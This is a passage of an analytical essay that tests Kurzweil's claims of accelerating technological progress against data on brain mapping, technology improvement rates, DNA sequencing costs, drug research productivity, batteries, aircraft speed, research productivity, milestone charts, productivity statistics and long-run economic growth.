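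The cubic millimetre of mouse cortex is about 0.2 per cent of a mouse brain, and its images take up about 1.6 petabytes, with voxels 4 nanometres wide and 40 nanometres deep. *Comparative prospects of imaging methods for whole-brain mammalian connectomics* (2025) estimates that, with coarser voxels of 18 nanometres on each side, images of a whole mouse brain would need 85.7 petabytes of storage and those of a human brain 205.7 exabytes, or 2,400 times as much. At the 2023 price of $11 per terabyte, the disks would cost about $940,000 for the mouse and $2.3 billion for the human. With the voxels of the cubic-millimetre project, the mouse brain would need about 800 petabytes, which is nine times as much data for the same number of connections.

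The amount of data grows with the cube of the resolution, which also explains why Kurzweil was too optimistic about this method. In 2001 he cited a plan to scan a mouse with a resolution just under 200 nanometres, which he called "very close" to the resolution needed. Going from 200 nanometres to 18 makes each voxel 11 times narrower but requires about 1,400 times as much data. Yearly doubling would have covered that gap in little more than a decade, but a quarter of a century after 2001, nobody has completed a wiring map of a whole mouse brain.

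### Data and understanding

Kurzweil wrote in 2001 that efforts to reverse-engineer the brain were only slightly behind the supply of scans. The neurobiologist David Linden rejected this in his 2011 essay *The Singularity Is Far*. Linden accepts that data about the brain grows exponentially and that the mind depends entirely on the nervous system, but he says Kurzweil is "conflating biological data collection with biological insight" and argues that understanding grows only linearly.

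Linden gives examples of large datasets that disappointed people who expected sudden answers. The Allen Brain Atlas shows where almost every gene is active in a mouse's brain, and researchers use it constantly, but he writes that it has produced few "Eureka!" moments. The human genome was also useful but didn't explain what makes people human. Linden credits most of the important ideas in genetics to small projects that advanced step by step.

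Linden also doubts that robots could scan the brain from inside. Brain cells are packed so tightly that a robot seven micrometres wide would be like a car crossing a parking lot where the vehicles are half an inch apart. It would also need a power source and a way to evade the brain's immune cells. His objection is strongest against robots that leave the bloodstream. Kurzweil's book also proposes robots that stay in the capillaries and either scan from there or reach out with an arm less than 20 nanometres wide. Nobody has built either kind.

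The economist Robin Hanson replied on his blog, Overcoming Bias. He agreed that Kurzweil seemed too optimistic but made two points against Linden:

- Linear progress does not imply any particular date. If researchers had come 20 per cent of the way and advanced 5 percentage points per decade, they would need another 160 years. Hanson asked Linden for his own estimates of both numbers.
- Copying a brain into a computer does not require understanding how it produces thought. It requires a wiring map and a good model of how each type of cell responds to its inputs.

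Hanson's first point exposes a weakness in both Linden's and Kurzweil's arguments. Neither has a unit for measuring how well we understand the brain, so calling the growth of that understanding "linear" or "exponential" is only an impression. The number of neuroscience papers grew almost linearly, but that measures researchers' output, not how much of the brain they can explain.

The second point holds for copying a particular brain, but not for Kurzweil's plan to learn general principles from scans and build new machines with them. That plan requires the understanding that Linden thinks comes slowly. Even a copy requires more than a map of the brain's wiring. Researchers have had such a map for the worm since 1986, but they still cannot simulate all of its behaviour, partly because the map does not show how strong each connection is or how each cell responds.

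Research on flies has given Hanson's view more support. In 2024 a team led by Philip Shiu built a computer model of the adult fly brain from its wiring map and predictions of whether each connection excites or inhibits, using the same simple model for every neuron. The team used the simulation to identify neurons involved in feeding and grooming, and experiments on real flies confirmed most of the predictions they tested. So a wiring map can quickly lead to new knowledge about particular circuits, even with crude models of the cells. It is much less clear that this approach can reproduce learning, which changes the connections themselves.

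Even complete measurements of the brain may not be enough to explain how it works. Kurzweil's book compares the brain to an unfamiliar computer, and suggests that engineers could explain its circuits once they had precise sensors in the right places. In 2017 Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tried standard neuroscience methods on a simulated microprocessor from the 1970s, with complete data on its roughly 3,500 transistors. When they disabled transistors one at a time, some of the losses stopped only one video game from running. Those transistors performed basic operations that the game happened to need, but a neuroscientist might have concluded that they were specific to that game. The methods revealed plenty of structure in the data but did not show how the chip works.

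In *Of Toasters and Molecular Ticker Tapes*, Kording (2011) was optimistic that molecular biology would transform the collection of brain data, which might then improve even faster than computers. He expected this to shift the bottleneck "from obtaining data to interpreting it".

### Did AI come from brain scans?

The main advances in AI did not come from brain scans, although neuroscience supplied some of the early ideas. In 1943, Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts based the first artificial neural network on a simplified account of how neurons fire. Part of the structure of networks that recognise images comes from electrode recordings of the visual cortex of cats, made around 1960. Both ideas came decades before the growth in data that Kurzweil charted.

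Developers train today's neural networks with backpropagation, which works backwards from each error to adjust the strength of the connections. Kurzweil himself wrote in 2005 that real brains could not learn this way, because they do not appear to have the necessary backward connections. Google researchers working on machine translation introduced the transformer, the design behind modern language models, in 2017. They did not need a map of the brain's language areas to build it, and its success depended on large amounts of text and computation.

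Kurzweil had mentioned a route closer to this one in the 2001 essay. He expected computers to learn by reading the world's books and magazines, which he thought they would be able to do on their own in the 2010s. But he considered copying the brain the most compelling way to obtain the software of intelligence. Progress in AI therefore supports his confidence in computing power much more than his use of the brain-scanning charts. A forecaster who thought machines could not hold a conversation until scientists had detailed models of the brain would have expected conversational machines to arrive far later than they did.

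Brain mapping has so far benefited from AI more than it has contributed to AI. Neural networks traced most of the adult fly's neurons through millions of images, and people then spent about 33 working years correcting the mistakes. A mouse brain has about 500 times as many neurons, so the same amount of correction per neuron would take more than 16,000 working years. Mapping a whole mouse brain will therefore require much more accurate tracing software.

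## Do technologies outside computing improve exponentially?

Technologies outside computing often improve exponentially too, but most take more than five years to double their performance. DNA sequencing improved much faster for four years, when its cost halved about every five months. The cost of computing has never fallen that fast for long. By contrast, the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about a hundredfold between 1950 and 2010.

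### The spread of rates

*Quantitative empirical trends in technical performance* (Magee, Basnet and colleagues, 2014) collected performance records for 28 technologies and found that an exponential curve fitted all of them well. The rates of improvement ranged from about 3 to about 65 per cent a year. According to the patent website IPWatchdog, the fastest to improve included optical and wireless communications, 3-D printing and MRI, while batteries, wind turbines and combustion engines improved more slowly.

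Performance rose exponentially even in fields where the number of patents did not. If patents are a fair measure of research effort, this is some evidence against Kurzweil's idea that growing investment raises the growth rate. But long records exist mostly for technologies that succeeded, so the 28 technologies, like those in the hindcasts, are not a random sample.

Singh, Triulzi and Magee (2020), in *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies*, tried to get around this problem by estimating rates from patents:

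1. They sorted about five million US patents granted between 1976 and 2015 into 1,757 groups, or domains, using the overlap between the American and international classification systems.
2. They gave each patent a centrality score between 0 and 1. A patent scores highly if it often lies on the paths of citations that connect earlier inventions to later ones, after an adjustment for its age and field.
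3. They took 30 technologies with measured performance and looked for a relation between centrality and improvement. Apart from a small statistical correction, the result was K = e^(6.22X − 4.97), where X is a domain's average centrality and K its yearly rate of improvement.
4. They applied this formula to all 1,757 domains.

The estimates range from 1.9 per cent a year, for mechanical hair removal and wrinkle treatment, to 228.8 per cent, for software that manages computer networks. A few very fast domains raise the average to 19 per cent, but more than 60 per cent of domains improve by less than 12.5 per cent a year. Only 201 domains, or 11 per cent, improve faster than computer chips, for which the study's estimate is 36.5 per cent.

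Differences in yearly rates that look modest become enormous over a few decades:

| Improvement per year | Doubling time | Improvement after 30 years | Domains with estimates near this rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 per cent | 23 years | 2.4 times | Candles, handles, hand tools |
| 10 per cent | 7 years | 17 times | Electric motors, filters for fluids |
| 40 per cent | 2 years | 24,000 times | Memory chips, semiconductor devices |

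*A comprehensive study of technological change*, an MIT News article on the published version of the study, gives the annual improvement rate for chips as both 36.5 and 42 per cent. These rates are nearly the same, because 36.5 per cent is compounded continuously, which is equivalent to 44 per cent over a full year.

The 11 per cent figure depends on counting every domain equally, so hammocks have the same weight as semiconductors. Among the 50 domains with the most patents, 19 improve faster than the chip rate. A large share of inventive activity is therefore in fast-improving fields, even though most kinds of technology improve slowly.

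The highest estimates are the least reliable. Raising a domain's average centrality from 0.5 to 0.6 nearly doubles its estimated rate, and centrality explains only about two-thirds of the variation among the 30 measured technologies. The estimate for network management, 228.8 per cent, literally means that it gets almost ten times better every year. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have rarely measured software performance over long periods, so nobody can check this estimate. The ranking of fast and slow fields is more believable than the exact rates at the top.

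### Reading DNA

Since 2001, the US National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI) has tracked the cost of sequencing at the centres it funds. *The NHGRI Genome Sequencing Cost Curve*, by Wetterstrand and LoTempio, describes how the institute compiled the figures, which are not adjusted for inflation. The 2022 cost at the end of the table's last row comes from DataHub, a website that republishes public data.

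| Period | Cost of a human genome | Time to halve |
|---|---|---|
| September 2001 to October 2007 | $95 million to $7.1 million | 20 months |
| October 2007 to October 2011 | $7.1 million to $7,743 | 5 months |
| October 2011 to April 2015 | $7,743 to $4,211 | 4 years |
| April to July 2015 | $4,211 to $1,363 | A threefold drop in one quarter |
| July 2015 to 2022 | $1,363 to $525 | About 5 years |

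Over the whole period, the cost of sequencing a genome halved every 14 months on average, but no single phase followed that trend. More than half of the halvings came in the four years after October 2007. A forecaster who extended the earlier trend from October 2007 would have expected a genome to cost $1.3 million in October 2011, about 170 times the actual figure. A forecaster who then extended the faster trend would have expected a genome to cost $20 by April 2015, when the actual cost was above $4,000.

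The sharp fall began when the centres changed their method. Until 2007 they used Sanger sequencing, which reads relatively long pieces of DNA in thin glass tubes. The new machines fixed millions of short fragments to a surface and read them all at once, mostly by photographing the chemical reactions that copied each fragment.

Because short fragments are harder to put in order, the centres had to read each part of the genome more times. NHGRI calculates the cost of a genome as

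cost per million bases × 3,000 × coverage,

where 3,000 is the size of the genome in millions of bases and coverage is the average number of times the machines read each base. In October 2007 this was $397 × 3,000 × 6, or $7.1 million. By April 2008 it was $15 × 3,000 × 30, or $1.4 million. Raw DNA data had become 26 times cheaper in six months, but a genome only five times cheaper.

The result is an estimate, and few of the centres' projects at the time were whole human genomes. A real project also takes years, so some of the work is done at the higher prices of earlier years. The dog genome, published in 2005, is similar in size to the human one and cost about $30 million, compared with $13.8 million on the curve for October 2005. The figures since 2008 also assume that researchers already have a reference genome to compare the fragments with, and assembling a genome without one costs more.

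Faster computers made the new method practical but explain little of the fall in cost. At 30-fold coverage, with fragments 100 bases long, software has to find the right place for about 900 million fragments, which 1980s computers could not have done cheaply. But NHGRI's figures exclude computing equipment and most of the later analysis, so cheaper computers could hardly have lowered them directly. Computing also improved too slowly to explain the fall. Doubling every two years gives a fourfold improvement over four years, while sequencing became 900 times cheaper in that time. The gains came mainly from new chemistry and from reading many fragments in parallel. The drop in 2015 came from a system by the American company Illumina that ran many machines side by side, with largely unchanged chemistry.

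The change of sequencing method fits Kurzweil's account of one paradigm replacing another. The slow years afterwards fit it less well, since several rival methods existed and none brought a comparable fall in cost. Weak competition may partly explain the slowdown. Illumina's machines soon dominated the sequencing centres' work, and NHGRI stopped collecting figures on two competing systems in 2013. If Illumina had little need to cut its prices, the cost curve understates how much the technology improved.

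Prices have fallen further since the series ended. Front Line Genomics, an industry publication, reports that Illumina claimed a cost of $200 per genome as of 2024, and in 2025 its competitor Ultima Genomics advertised $80. Such prices usually cover only chemicals and other supplies, whereas NHGRI's figures include labour, machines and overheads, so the companies' prices can't be used to extend the curve. Wetterstrand and LoTempio doubt that any single curve can continue it, because newer machines that read much longer pieces of DNA cost more but produce more useful data.

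### Finding new drugs

In 2012 Jack Scannell and his colleagues counted the new drugs that US regulators approved for every billion dollars, adjusted for inflation, that the industry spent on research. The number had halved about every nine years since 1950. They called this Eroom's law, after "Moore" spelled backwards. Scannell's later essay, *Eroom's Law and the decline in the productivity of biopharmaceutical R&D*, puts the total fall by 2010 at roughly a hundredfold.

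Regulators approved 20 to 30 new drugs a year for decades, and patients kept access to nearly all the older ones, so the stock of medicines grew throughout. But the amount companies spent to add each new drug changed.

During the same sixty years, many drug research tools improved enormously. DNA sequencing became far cheaper, labs automated the testing of huge numbers of chemicals, and chemists began designing molecules on computers. If better tools were enough to speed up a field, drug discovery would have accelerated.

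Scannell and his colleagues offered four explanations in 2012:

- New drugs have to improve on all the old ones. They compared this to a world in which people could listen to the Beatles for free and would only buy new songs that were better.
- Regulators became more cautious after each safety scandal and rarely relaxed the rules afterwards.
- Companies with large profits added staff and projects without getting much in return.
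- Researchers put too much faith in testing vast numbers of molecules against a single target in the laboratory, which often fails to predict what will work in a patient.

In his later essay, Scannell combines the first and last of these into one mechanism. When researchers have a good laboratory model of a disease, such as an infected animal, they find effective drugs. Once the patents expire, generic copies often sell for about a tenth of the price. Generics made up a third of American prescriptions in 1994 and now account for more than 90 per cent. Companies can earn little by competing with them, so they move from diseases with good laboratory models to diseases with poor ones, such as advanced Alzheimer's.

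Scannell and Jim Bosley calculated in 2016 that a fall of 0.1 in the correlation between laboratory results and results in patients can offset the benefit of testing ten or even a hundred times as many molecules. Most of the exponential improvement in drug research was in the number of molecules that laboratories could make and test, which was not the main obstacle.

The decline has at least slowed since 2010. Annual approvals roughly doubled, partly because genetics helped researchers match treatments to patients with rare inherited diseases, though each new drug now suits fewer people. Deloitte, a consultancy that follows twenty large companies, estimates that the average cost of bringing a drug to market rose from $1.19 billion in 2010 to $2.67 billion in 2025. Under Eroom's law, the real cost would have tripled over that period, but it rose by about 50 per cent if Deloitte's figures are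 not adjusted for inflation.

Other evidence is less encouraging. *The pharmaceutical productivity gap* (2024), a review of the 200 largest companies and more than 80,000 clinical trials, estimates that a new drug costs more than $3.5 billion and describes recent improvements in productivity as transient. Deloitte found that companies' expected return on research had recovered to 7 per cent by 2025, but would have been only 2.9 per cent without the new class of obesity and diabetes drugs.

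That class of drugs also shows the weakness of Eroom's law, which counts every approval equally, whether the drug helps a few hundred people or many millions. Scannell would prefer to count the years of healthy life that drugs add, but nobody can measure these precisely. Productivity measured by health could have fallen by much more or much less than a hundredfold.

*Decelerating change in the pharmaceutical industry*, a post on the physics blog Soft Machines, extended Eroom's law to 2329, when developing one drug would cost more than the entire world economy produces. The author called the extrapolation "ludicrous" and meant it as a reply to Kurzweil. The drug trend had lasted about sixty years, as long as many of the trends in Kurzweil's books, but it showed progress slowing rather than accelerating.

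### Batteries and aircraft

The rate of progress in batteries depends heavily on what people measure. The research firm BloombergNEF put the average price of a lithium-ion battery pack at $108 per kilowatt-hour in 2025, down from roughly $1,400 in 2010, adjusted for inflation. The price fell by about 16 per cent a year on average, halving every four years, although it rose in 2022 when lithium became scarce. Singh and colleagues' estimate of 13.3 per cent a year for batteries and fuel cells is close to that rate.

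Battery energy per kilogram has grown much more slowly. The first commercial lithium-ion cells, in 1991, stored about 80 watt-hours per kilogram, and good cells now store almost 300, so energy density has doubled about every 18 years. Falling prices have been enough to make electric cars competitive in many markets, but weight matters more for a long-distance electric airliner. Jet fuel holds about 40 times as much energy per kilogram, and at the past rate batteries would need about 95 years to catch up. Electric motors waste less energy than jet engines, which narrows the gap, but chemical limits may end the trend long before then.

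Aircraft speed shows that an exponential trend can stop. The first scheduled airline carried passengers across Tampa Bay in 1914 at about 100 kilometres an hour. In 1958 the Boeing 707 began to carry passengers across the Atlantic at about 900. Speed had doubled every 14 years between those dates, but airliners still fly at about 900 kilometres an hour. If the trend had continued, they would fly at about 27,000 in 2026, nearly as fast as a satellite in low orbit.

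Airliners stopped getting faster when passengers were no longer willing to pay for more speed, well short of any physical limit. Concorde carried passengers at about 2,180 kilometres an hour from 1976 to 2003. But drag rises steeply near the speed of sound, so Concorde burned far more fuel per passenger than ordinary jets, and its sonic boom kept it from flying at full speed over most land.

Aviation has improved in ways other than speed. Fuel use per passenger on new jets has fallen by about 1 per cent a year since 1970. Arnold Barnett of MIT has calculated that the risk of dying on a commercial flight has halved about every ten years since the late 1960s. Someone who wants to show that aviation still improves exponentially can therefore measure safety instead of speed. The safety gains are real and valuable, but forecasters who choose the measure after seeing the results can find an exponential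 trend in almost any successful technology.

### Does the law cover only information technologies?

Kurzweil can answer that drugs, batteries and aircraft are outside his theory, since he now limits the law of accelerating returns to information technologies. This reply is circular unless people can identify an information technology without looking at how fast it improves.

Economists drew up patent categories without regard to growth rates, so the categories can be used to test whether computing improves faster than other technologies. Singh and colleagues estimate that 106 of the 174 domains in the computers and communications category (61 per cent) improved faster than the chip rate, compared with about 6 per cent of all other domains. Kurzweil was therefore right to expect a difference between computing and most other technologies.

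The label doesn't guarantee fast improvement, though. Nearly four in ten of the computing and communications domains improve more slowly than chips, and almost half of the 201 fastest domains are in other categories. Some of those are probably software under another heading. For example, the study estimates that software for monitoring and controlling engines improves by 176 per cent a year, while combustion engines improve by 14 per cent. Nobody has measured most software directly, so the test also depends on the assumption that central patents indicate fast progress in software as they do elsewhere.

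Information technologies can be defined more strictly by their purpose, which is to store, send or process information. DNA sequencing then qualifies because its product is data. So do processor clock speeds, which levelled off, and recordings of individual neurons, which on most estimates have grown much more slowly than transistor counts. Magnetic storage also qualifies, and has improved by an estimated 19.5 per cent a year. The cost of computation on CPUs fell more slowly from 2015 to 2022 than battery prices have fallen since 2010. Under this definition, information technologies often improve rapidly, but there are too many exceptions to call this a law.

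Kurzweil uses the term "information technology" loosely. He has argued that biology and medicine became information technologies once scientists could read and edit genes, and he has applied his law of accelerating returns to solar panels, even though they produce electricity rather than information. A definition that covered everything that uses digital data would include 3-D printing, one of the fastest of Magee's 28 technologies, because the printers work from digital files. It would also include many modern milling machines, which work from digital files too, and drug companies, which have relied on computers for decades. Nearly every industry would qualify, including those that improve slowly. Without that definition, Kurzweil needs some other reason to include solar panels and leave out aircraft.

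Researchers completed the Human Genome Project in 2003, and drug approvals began to rise about seven years later, partly because of genetics. This gives Kurzweil some support. But approvals only doubled, while sequencing became more than ten thousand times cheaper between 2003 and 2015. Drugs still have to be tested in people, and patients in a clinical trial take as long to recover or fall ill as they did before.

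Information technologies can be expected to improve faster on average because the same message can be stored in a much smaller piece of matter, so engineers can keep shrinking the device without losing what people want from it. Sequencing has the same advantage, since a tiny spot of DNA carries the same text as a large one. An airliner has to carry people of a fixed size, and a battery's energy depends on the amount of material that reacts, so neither can shrink in this way. 3-D printing is an exception, since its products can't shrink either. But before anyone has plotted a product's growth, a forecaster can judge whether it can shrink and still do its job.

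## Is technological progress as a whole accelerating?

By most broad measures, technological progress is not accelerating now. American productivity grew fastest in the middle of the twentieth century, and world output has grown more slowly since 1990 than one would expect from its longer history. Over the past ten thousand years, though, economic growth has sped up enormously, so a further acceleration would have precedent.

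### Fast parts and slow parts

Suppose a new drug takes ten years to develop, three for work on computers and seven for tests in people. If computers become a thousand times faster, the three years shrink to about a day. Development then takes about seven years, so it is only 1.4 times as fast as before. Another thousandfold improvement would save about one more day.

An economy has the same problem, although its slow parts do not set such a rigid limit. Its productivity growth is roughly the average of the growth rates of its parts, weighted by spending on each. Suppose productivity rises by 40 per cent a year in computing and by 1 per cent a year in everything else. If computing stays at 4 per cent of spending, overall productivity keeps rising by 2.6 per cent a year, however cheap computing becomes. Growth speeds up to 4.9 per cent if computing's share rises to 10 per cent, and slows to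 1.8 per cent if it falls to 2 per cent.

Whether a fast trend speeds up progress as a whole therefore depends on how buyers respond when something becomes cheaper. Nordhaus (2017), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, measures this response with the elasticity of substitution, which is how strongly buyers switch to whatever has become relatively cheap. If it is above one, they switch so much that the cheaper product's share of spending rises. If it is below one, the share falls and the slow parts of the economy come to dominate.

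Nordhaus examined 89 categories of American consumer spending from 1929 to 2012. The categories whose prices fell fastest tended to lose a little of their share of spending. This slowed the growth of total consumption, but only by about 0.1 percentage points a year. Information technology's share rose while its prices fell, but the category was too small a part of the total to reverse the pattern.

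Performance gains may also bring smaller benefits as they accumulate. In 1999 Theo Claasen, then chief technology officer of Philips Semiconductors, proposed that usefulness rises with the logarithm of technology. Under this rule, going from 8 to 16 gigabytes of memory helps a user as much as going from 16 to 32. If performance doubles every two years, it rises 1,024-fold in twenty years, but usefulness rises by only ten equal steps.

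*Classen's law* (2009), a post on a personal blog, concludes against Kurzweil's argument that usefulness could grow exponentially only if technology grew as a double exponential. Kurzweil did claim a double exponential for computing, but even then usefulness would grow slowly. On the curve he fitted to 49 machines, the logarithm of computation per dollar, measured from the curve's lower limit, grows 3.4-fold in a century. If usefulness followed that logarithm, it would rise by about 1.2 per cent a year.

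Claasen's law is a rule of thumb, and it is hard to test because usefulness has no agreed unit. It also ignores thresholds. If a phone is slightly too slow to play video, for example, doubling its speed lets people watch films on it.

### More researchers for the same progress

Kurzweil expects progress to speed up because better tools help people make still better ones. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, measured whether researchers have in fact become more productive. They define research productivity as the rate of improvement in a technology divided by the research effort spent on it:

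research productivity = percentage improvement per year / effective number of researchers

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" measures research productivity in computer chips as the rate of improvement divided by the number of researchers. It takes the rate of improvement from Moore's law, since doubling every two years is a constant rate of about 35 per cent a year, compounded continuously. It estimates the number of researchers by dividing the total research spending of companies in the industry by the wages of skilled workers. This number was more than 18 times as large in 2014 as in 1971. Because the rate of improvement stayed the same, research productivity fell to less than an eighteenth of its earlier level, halving about every ten years.

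That period contains about 21 doublings, so each one took roughly 14 per cent more researchers than the one before. If the number of researchers had stayed at its 1971 level and each doubling had become harder at the same rate, the number of transistors on a chip would have risen about a thousandfold by 2014, instead of about three-millionfold.

Bloom and colleagues found that research productivity had declined elsewhere too. Yields of maize, soybeans, cotton and wheat kept rising at a fairly steady rate while research to improve them grew several times over. For cancer and heart disease, the years of life saved per clinical trial or scientific paper rose until the mid-1980s and then fell. Research productivity also fell at most of the companies they studied. In the American economy as a whole, research effort had risen 23-fold since the 1930s while productivity growth had slowed.

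Studies of single products show that it takes more researchers each decade to keep one crop's yield rising at the same rate. A growing variety of products cannot explain this, though it might explain the figure for the whole economy, where researchers have more things to improve as the economy grows.

A harder objection is to measuring progress as percentage improvement. Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, a short comment on the paper, accepts that ideas become harder to find by that measure but questions why it should be the benchmark. Measured in transistors added to a chip each year, progress was about three million times as fast in 2014 as in 1971, and each researcher accounted for more than 150,000 times as many added transistors.

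The percentage is the better measure for testing Kurzweil's claim, because his model assumes that a given effort raises computing power by at least a constant percentage. It is also better if Claasen was right about usefulness. But someone who needs a fixed amount of computation, such as enough to simulate a particular molecule, cares about the absolute number.

The 18-fold figure can also overstate the decline because it sets all of the chip companies' research spending against one measure of progress. The companies were trying to make transistors faster, cheaper and more efficient as well as more numerous, and they were developing many kinds of chip. Counting clock speed as well would not make the decline much smaller, since clock speed almost stopped rising after 2004 while research spending kept growing. The starting year also affects the figure, because in 1971 the industry was young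 and did little research by later standards.

These objections don't show that better tools are enough to speed up progress. The researchers of 2014 designed chips with far more powerful computers than those of 1971, so the 18-fold decline already includes whatever help those computers gave. New problems became harder faster than the tools improved. Progress continued at the old rate because companies increased their research by almost 7 per cent a year, more than twice the growth rate of the American economy. Research in one industry cannot grow faster than the whole economy indefinitely, unless machines can replace expensive researchers.

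### Charts of milestones

Kurzweil's broadest evidence for acceleration is a chart of major events from the origin of life to the personal computer. The horizontal axis shows how long ago each event happened, and the vertical axis shows the time until the next one. Both axes are logarithmic. The points lie close to a straight line that slopes down towards the present, so the gaps between events appear to shrink from billions of years to a few decades.

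Part of this pattern follows from the way the chart is drawn. Every event on the list is in the past, so the gap between one event and the next can't be longer than the first event's age. An event 1,000 years ago can have a gap of at most 1,000 years after it, and an event 50 years ago a gap of at most 50. On a chart that runs from billions of years to tens of years, points that all lie somewhat below this limit look like a line.

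The choice of events can produce the rest of the apparent acceleration. Suppose important events have always happened at the same rate, but list-makers choose one from about 1,000 years ago, one from 100 years ago and one from 10 years ago because they know more about recent history. The gaps are then 900 and 90 years, which looks like a tenfold acceleration. The writer Kevin Kelly pointed out in 2006 that a chart of this kind would seem to lead to the present whenever someone drew it. Kurzweil's list combines art and early cities in one event but counts the computer and the personal computer separately.

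Kurzweil answered the charge of selective choice by plotting lists of events compiled by other people. His 2005 book combines 15 of them, including ones from the astronomer Carl Sagan and the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, and they show much the same trend. If the lists were independent, their agreement would rule out one author's preferences as the explanation, but the trend could still arise because all 15 authors knew more about recent events.

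The lists were not independent. Modis (2006), in *The Singularity Myth*, explains that Kurzweil took them from two articles of his. Theodore Modis, a physicist and forecaster, had assembled 14 lists, with these weaknesses:

- One list, from the Nobel laureate Paul Boyer, came without dates, and Modis added them himself.
- Another consisted of Modis's own guesses, which the other lists had influenced.
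- One came from an assignment that a biology professor had posted online for a class.
- Only Sagan's list covered the whole period from the big bang to the internet with its own dates. Most of the others came from specialists who covered the period they knew best, which gave some parts of history too much weight.

Kurzweil's fifteenth list was an average that Modis had calculated from 13 of the others.

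Modis had used the lists to make his own forecast. *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity* (Modis, 2024) describes how he reduced them to 28 milestones and assumed that all were equally important. He treated a shorter gap between milestones as a sign of greater complexity, and fitted both an exponential and a logistic curve to the results. The logistic curve fitted slightly better, but he thought the data too uncertain for the difference to mean much.

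The two curves give very different forecasts. Modis dated the internet milestone to 1995. If the exponential pattern continued, he expected the next milestone around 2008 and a new one every six months by about 2020. The logistic curve put the next milestone in 2033. In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, Modis (2012) adds that the exponential pattern would bring more milestones in 2025 alone than in the entire twentieth century. Modern AI could reasonably count as a milestone, but it is hard to find several others from 2025 that compare with antibiotics, nuclear energy and the structure of DNA.

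That is a clear failure for the exponential version, but Modis's alternative has not done well either. He argues that all natural growth follows S-curves and that a trend which already has a large effect on society cannot grow much further. In 2012 he expected the number of transistors on a processor to rise less than eightfold before reaching its ceiling. Intel's largest processor that year had 3.1 billion, which put the ceiling below 25 billion, but Nvidia's B200 has 208 billion. He also expected internet use to grow slowly for about a decade, but the number of users tripled between 2011 and 2025. He was right that exponential growth must end, but his method of predicting when was unreliable.

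### Productivity since the 1920s

Economists usually measure technological progress by productivity, which does not depend on anyone's list of important inventions. Labour productivity is output per hour of work. Total factor productivity compares output with all the labour and capital used to produce it, so it rises when people find better ways to use the same resources.

In his 2016 book *The Rise and Fall of American Growth*, the economist Robert Gordon used data on total factor productivity in the United States to argue that the greatest period of progress is over. Productivity grew by about 1.9 per cent a year from 1920 to 1970, 0.6 per cent a year from then until 1994, 1.0 per cent during the internet boom of the following decade, and 0.4 per cent from 2004 to 2014.

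Gordon's explanation is that the inventions of the late nineteenth century, including electricity, running water, the internal combustion engine and modern medicine, changed almost every part of life, from homes and farms to factories and travel. Many of the gains could happen only once, such as replacing a city's horses with cars or connecting its houses to clean water. Computers have mostly changed how people communicate, find information and entertain themselves, activities that account for a much smaller share of their spending.

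Critics reply that official figures miss many digital benefits, because free maps and search engines add little to measured output. Hal Varian, then Google's chief economist, said that statisticians had no good way to measure what was happening in Silicon Valley. Gordon answers that the figures have always missed a great deal, including the value of clean water and the fall in infant deaths. Mismeasurement explains a slowdown only if it has become worse. Nordhaus reasoned that if computers were improving much faster than the figures showed, the industries that use them should have had unexpectedly rapid productivity growth. He found no broad increase of that kind up to 2014.

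More recent figures show productivity growing faster than Gordon forecast but far more slowly than the strongest claims of acceleration implied. In November 2026 the US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that output per hour in American businesses outside farming was 2.1 per cent higher in the third quarter than a year earlier. That rate was at the low end of the range for the past two years and close to the American average since the Second World War. Gordon had forecast 1.2 per cent a year for 2015 to 2040. The TCS Daily commentary that applied Kurzweil's doubling to productivity had projected 14 per cent a year for the decade ending in 2025.

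### Nordhaus's tests for a singularity

Average productivity growth could look ordinary even if explosive growth were coming, so Nordhaus worked out what should change first. In his model, workers and "information capital", such as computers and software, produce everything. Information capital improves rapidly while the number of workers stays fixed. If information capital can replace workers easily enough, its share of production grows. Computers then increasingly help to produce more computers, and the economy's growth rate keeps rising.

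In one simulation, information capital becomes 10 per cent more productive each year and the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is 1.25. Economic growth stays ordinary for decades, then exceeds any normal rate after about 70 years. Wages also soar, because output grows much faster than workers' share of it falls.

Nordhaus compared six predictions with American data up to about 2014.

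| What should happen before a singularity | What the data showed |
|---|---|
| Capital can easily replace labour | Unclear, with an elasticity close to one |
| Productivity growth rises | No, it peaked in the 1950s |
| Capital receives a growing share of income | Yes, by almost half a percentage point a year since 2000 |
| The capital stock grows ever faster relative to output | No, the ratio fell slowly |
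| Information capital becomes a larger share of all capital | Yes, but slowly |
| Productivity accelerates in industries outside computing | No |

He defined the singularity as the point at which the economy grows by more than 20 per cent a year. In the simulation this happens when capital receives about 80 per cent of income. Extending the trend since 2000, he found that capital's share of American income would reach that level around 2100, give or take 20 years. The trend in information capital gave a later date.

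These dates are correct only if the trends continue at the same pace, which is an odd assumption for a test of acceleration. If machines rapidly became better at replacing workers, the elasticity itself would rise, and earlier data could give little warning. *Failed Singularity Model*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, also points out that growth accelerates in this model even though the rate of innovation never changes. The tests therefore count against one route to explosive growth, in which capital gradually replaces labour. They do not directly test Kurzweil's claim that invention itself speeds up, although the fact that productivity growth has not risen is evidence against that too.

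### Ten thousand years of growth

A century of American data is short compared with human history, and the longer record does show acceleration. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 2000) describes the past two million years as three periods of roughly exponential growth. The world economy doubled about every 224,000 years when people lived by hunting and about every 909 years under farming. In Hanson's preferred model, industry doubles every 6.3 years, but its growth is still mixed with that of the older economy.

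Hanson notes that many things grow faster than the economy but almost always slow down when the size of the economy begins to limit them. Very rarely, one changes the economy so much that everything else speeds up to match. He suggests that science may be an example. The number of scientific journals has doubled about every 15 years since 1750. World output took about a century to double in 1750, but only about 15 years by the twentieth century.

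This is the best historical precedent for treating a fast trend as an early sign of general acceleration. But Hanson identified it in hindsight, and by his account such a change has happened only twice since humans began to spread, with farming and with industry. Most fast trends during that time led to no such change.

Another change of the same relative size would make the economy double every one to three weeks. Hanson's preferred model is a poor guide to when this would happen, since it suggests a date of 1976 or 1996. It also places the midpoint of the shift to industrial growth in 2020, when the economy should have been doubling about every 12.6 years. World output took 19 years to double, from 2000 to 2019.

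Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, treats the same history as one continuous acceleration. He estimates that world output was $1.6 billion in 10,000 BCE, in 1990 dollars, from a population of four million living on about $400 each. By 2019 it was $73.6 trillion. In the simplest version of his model, the growth rate depends on the size of the economy, y:

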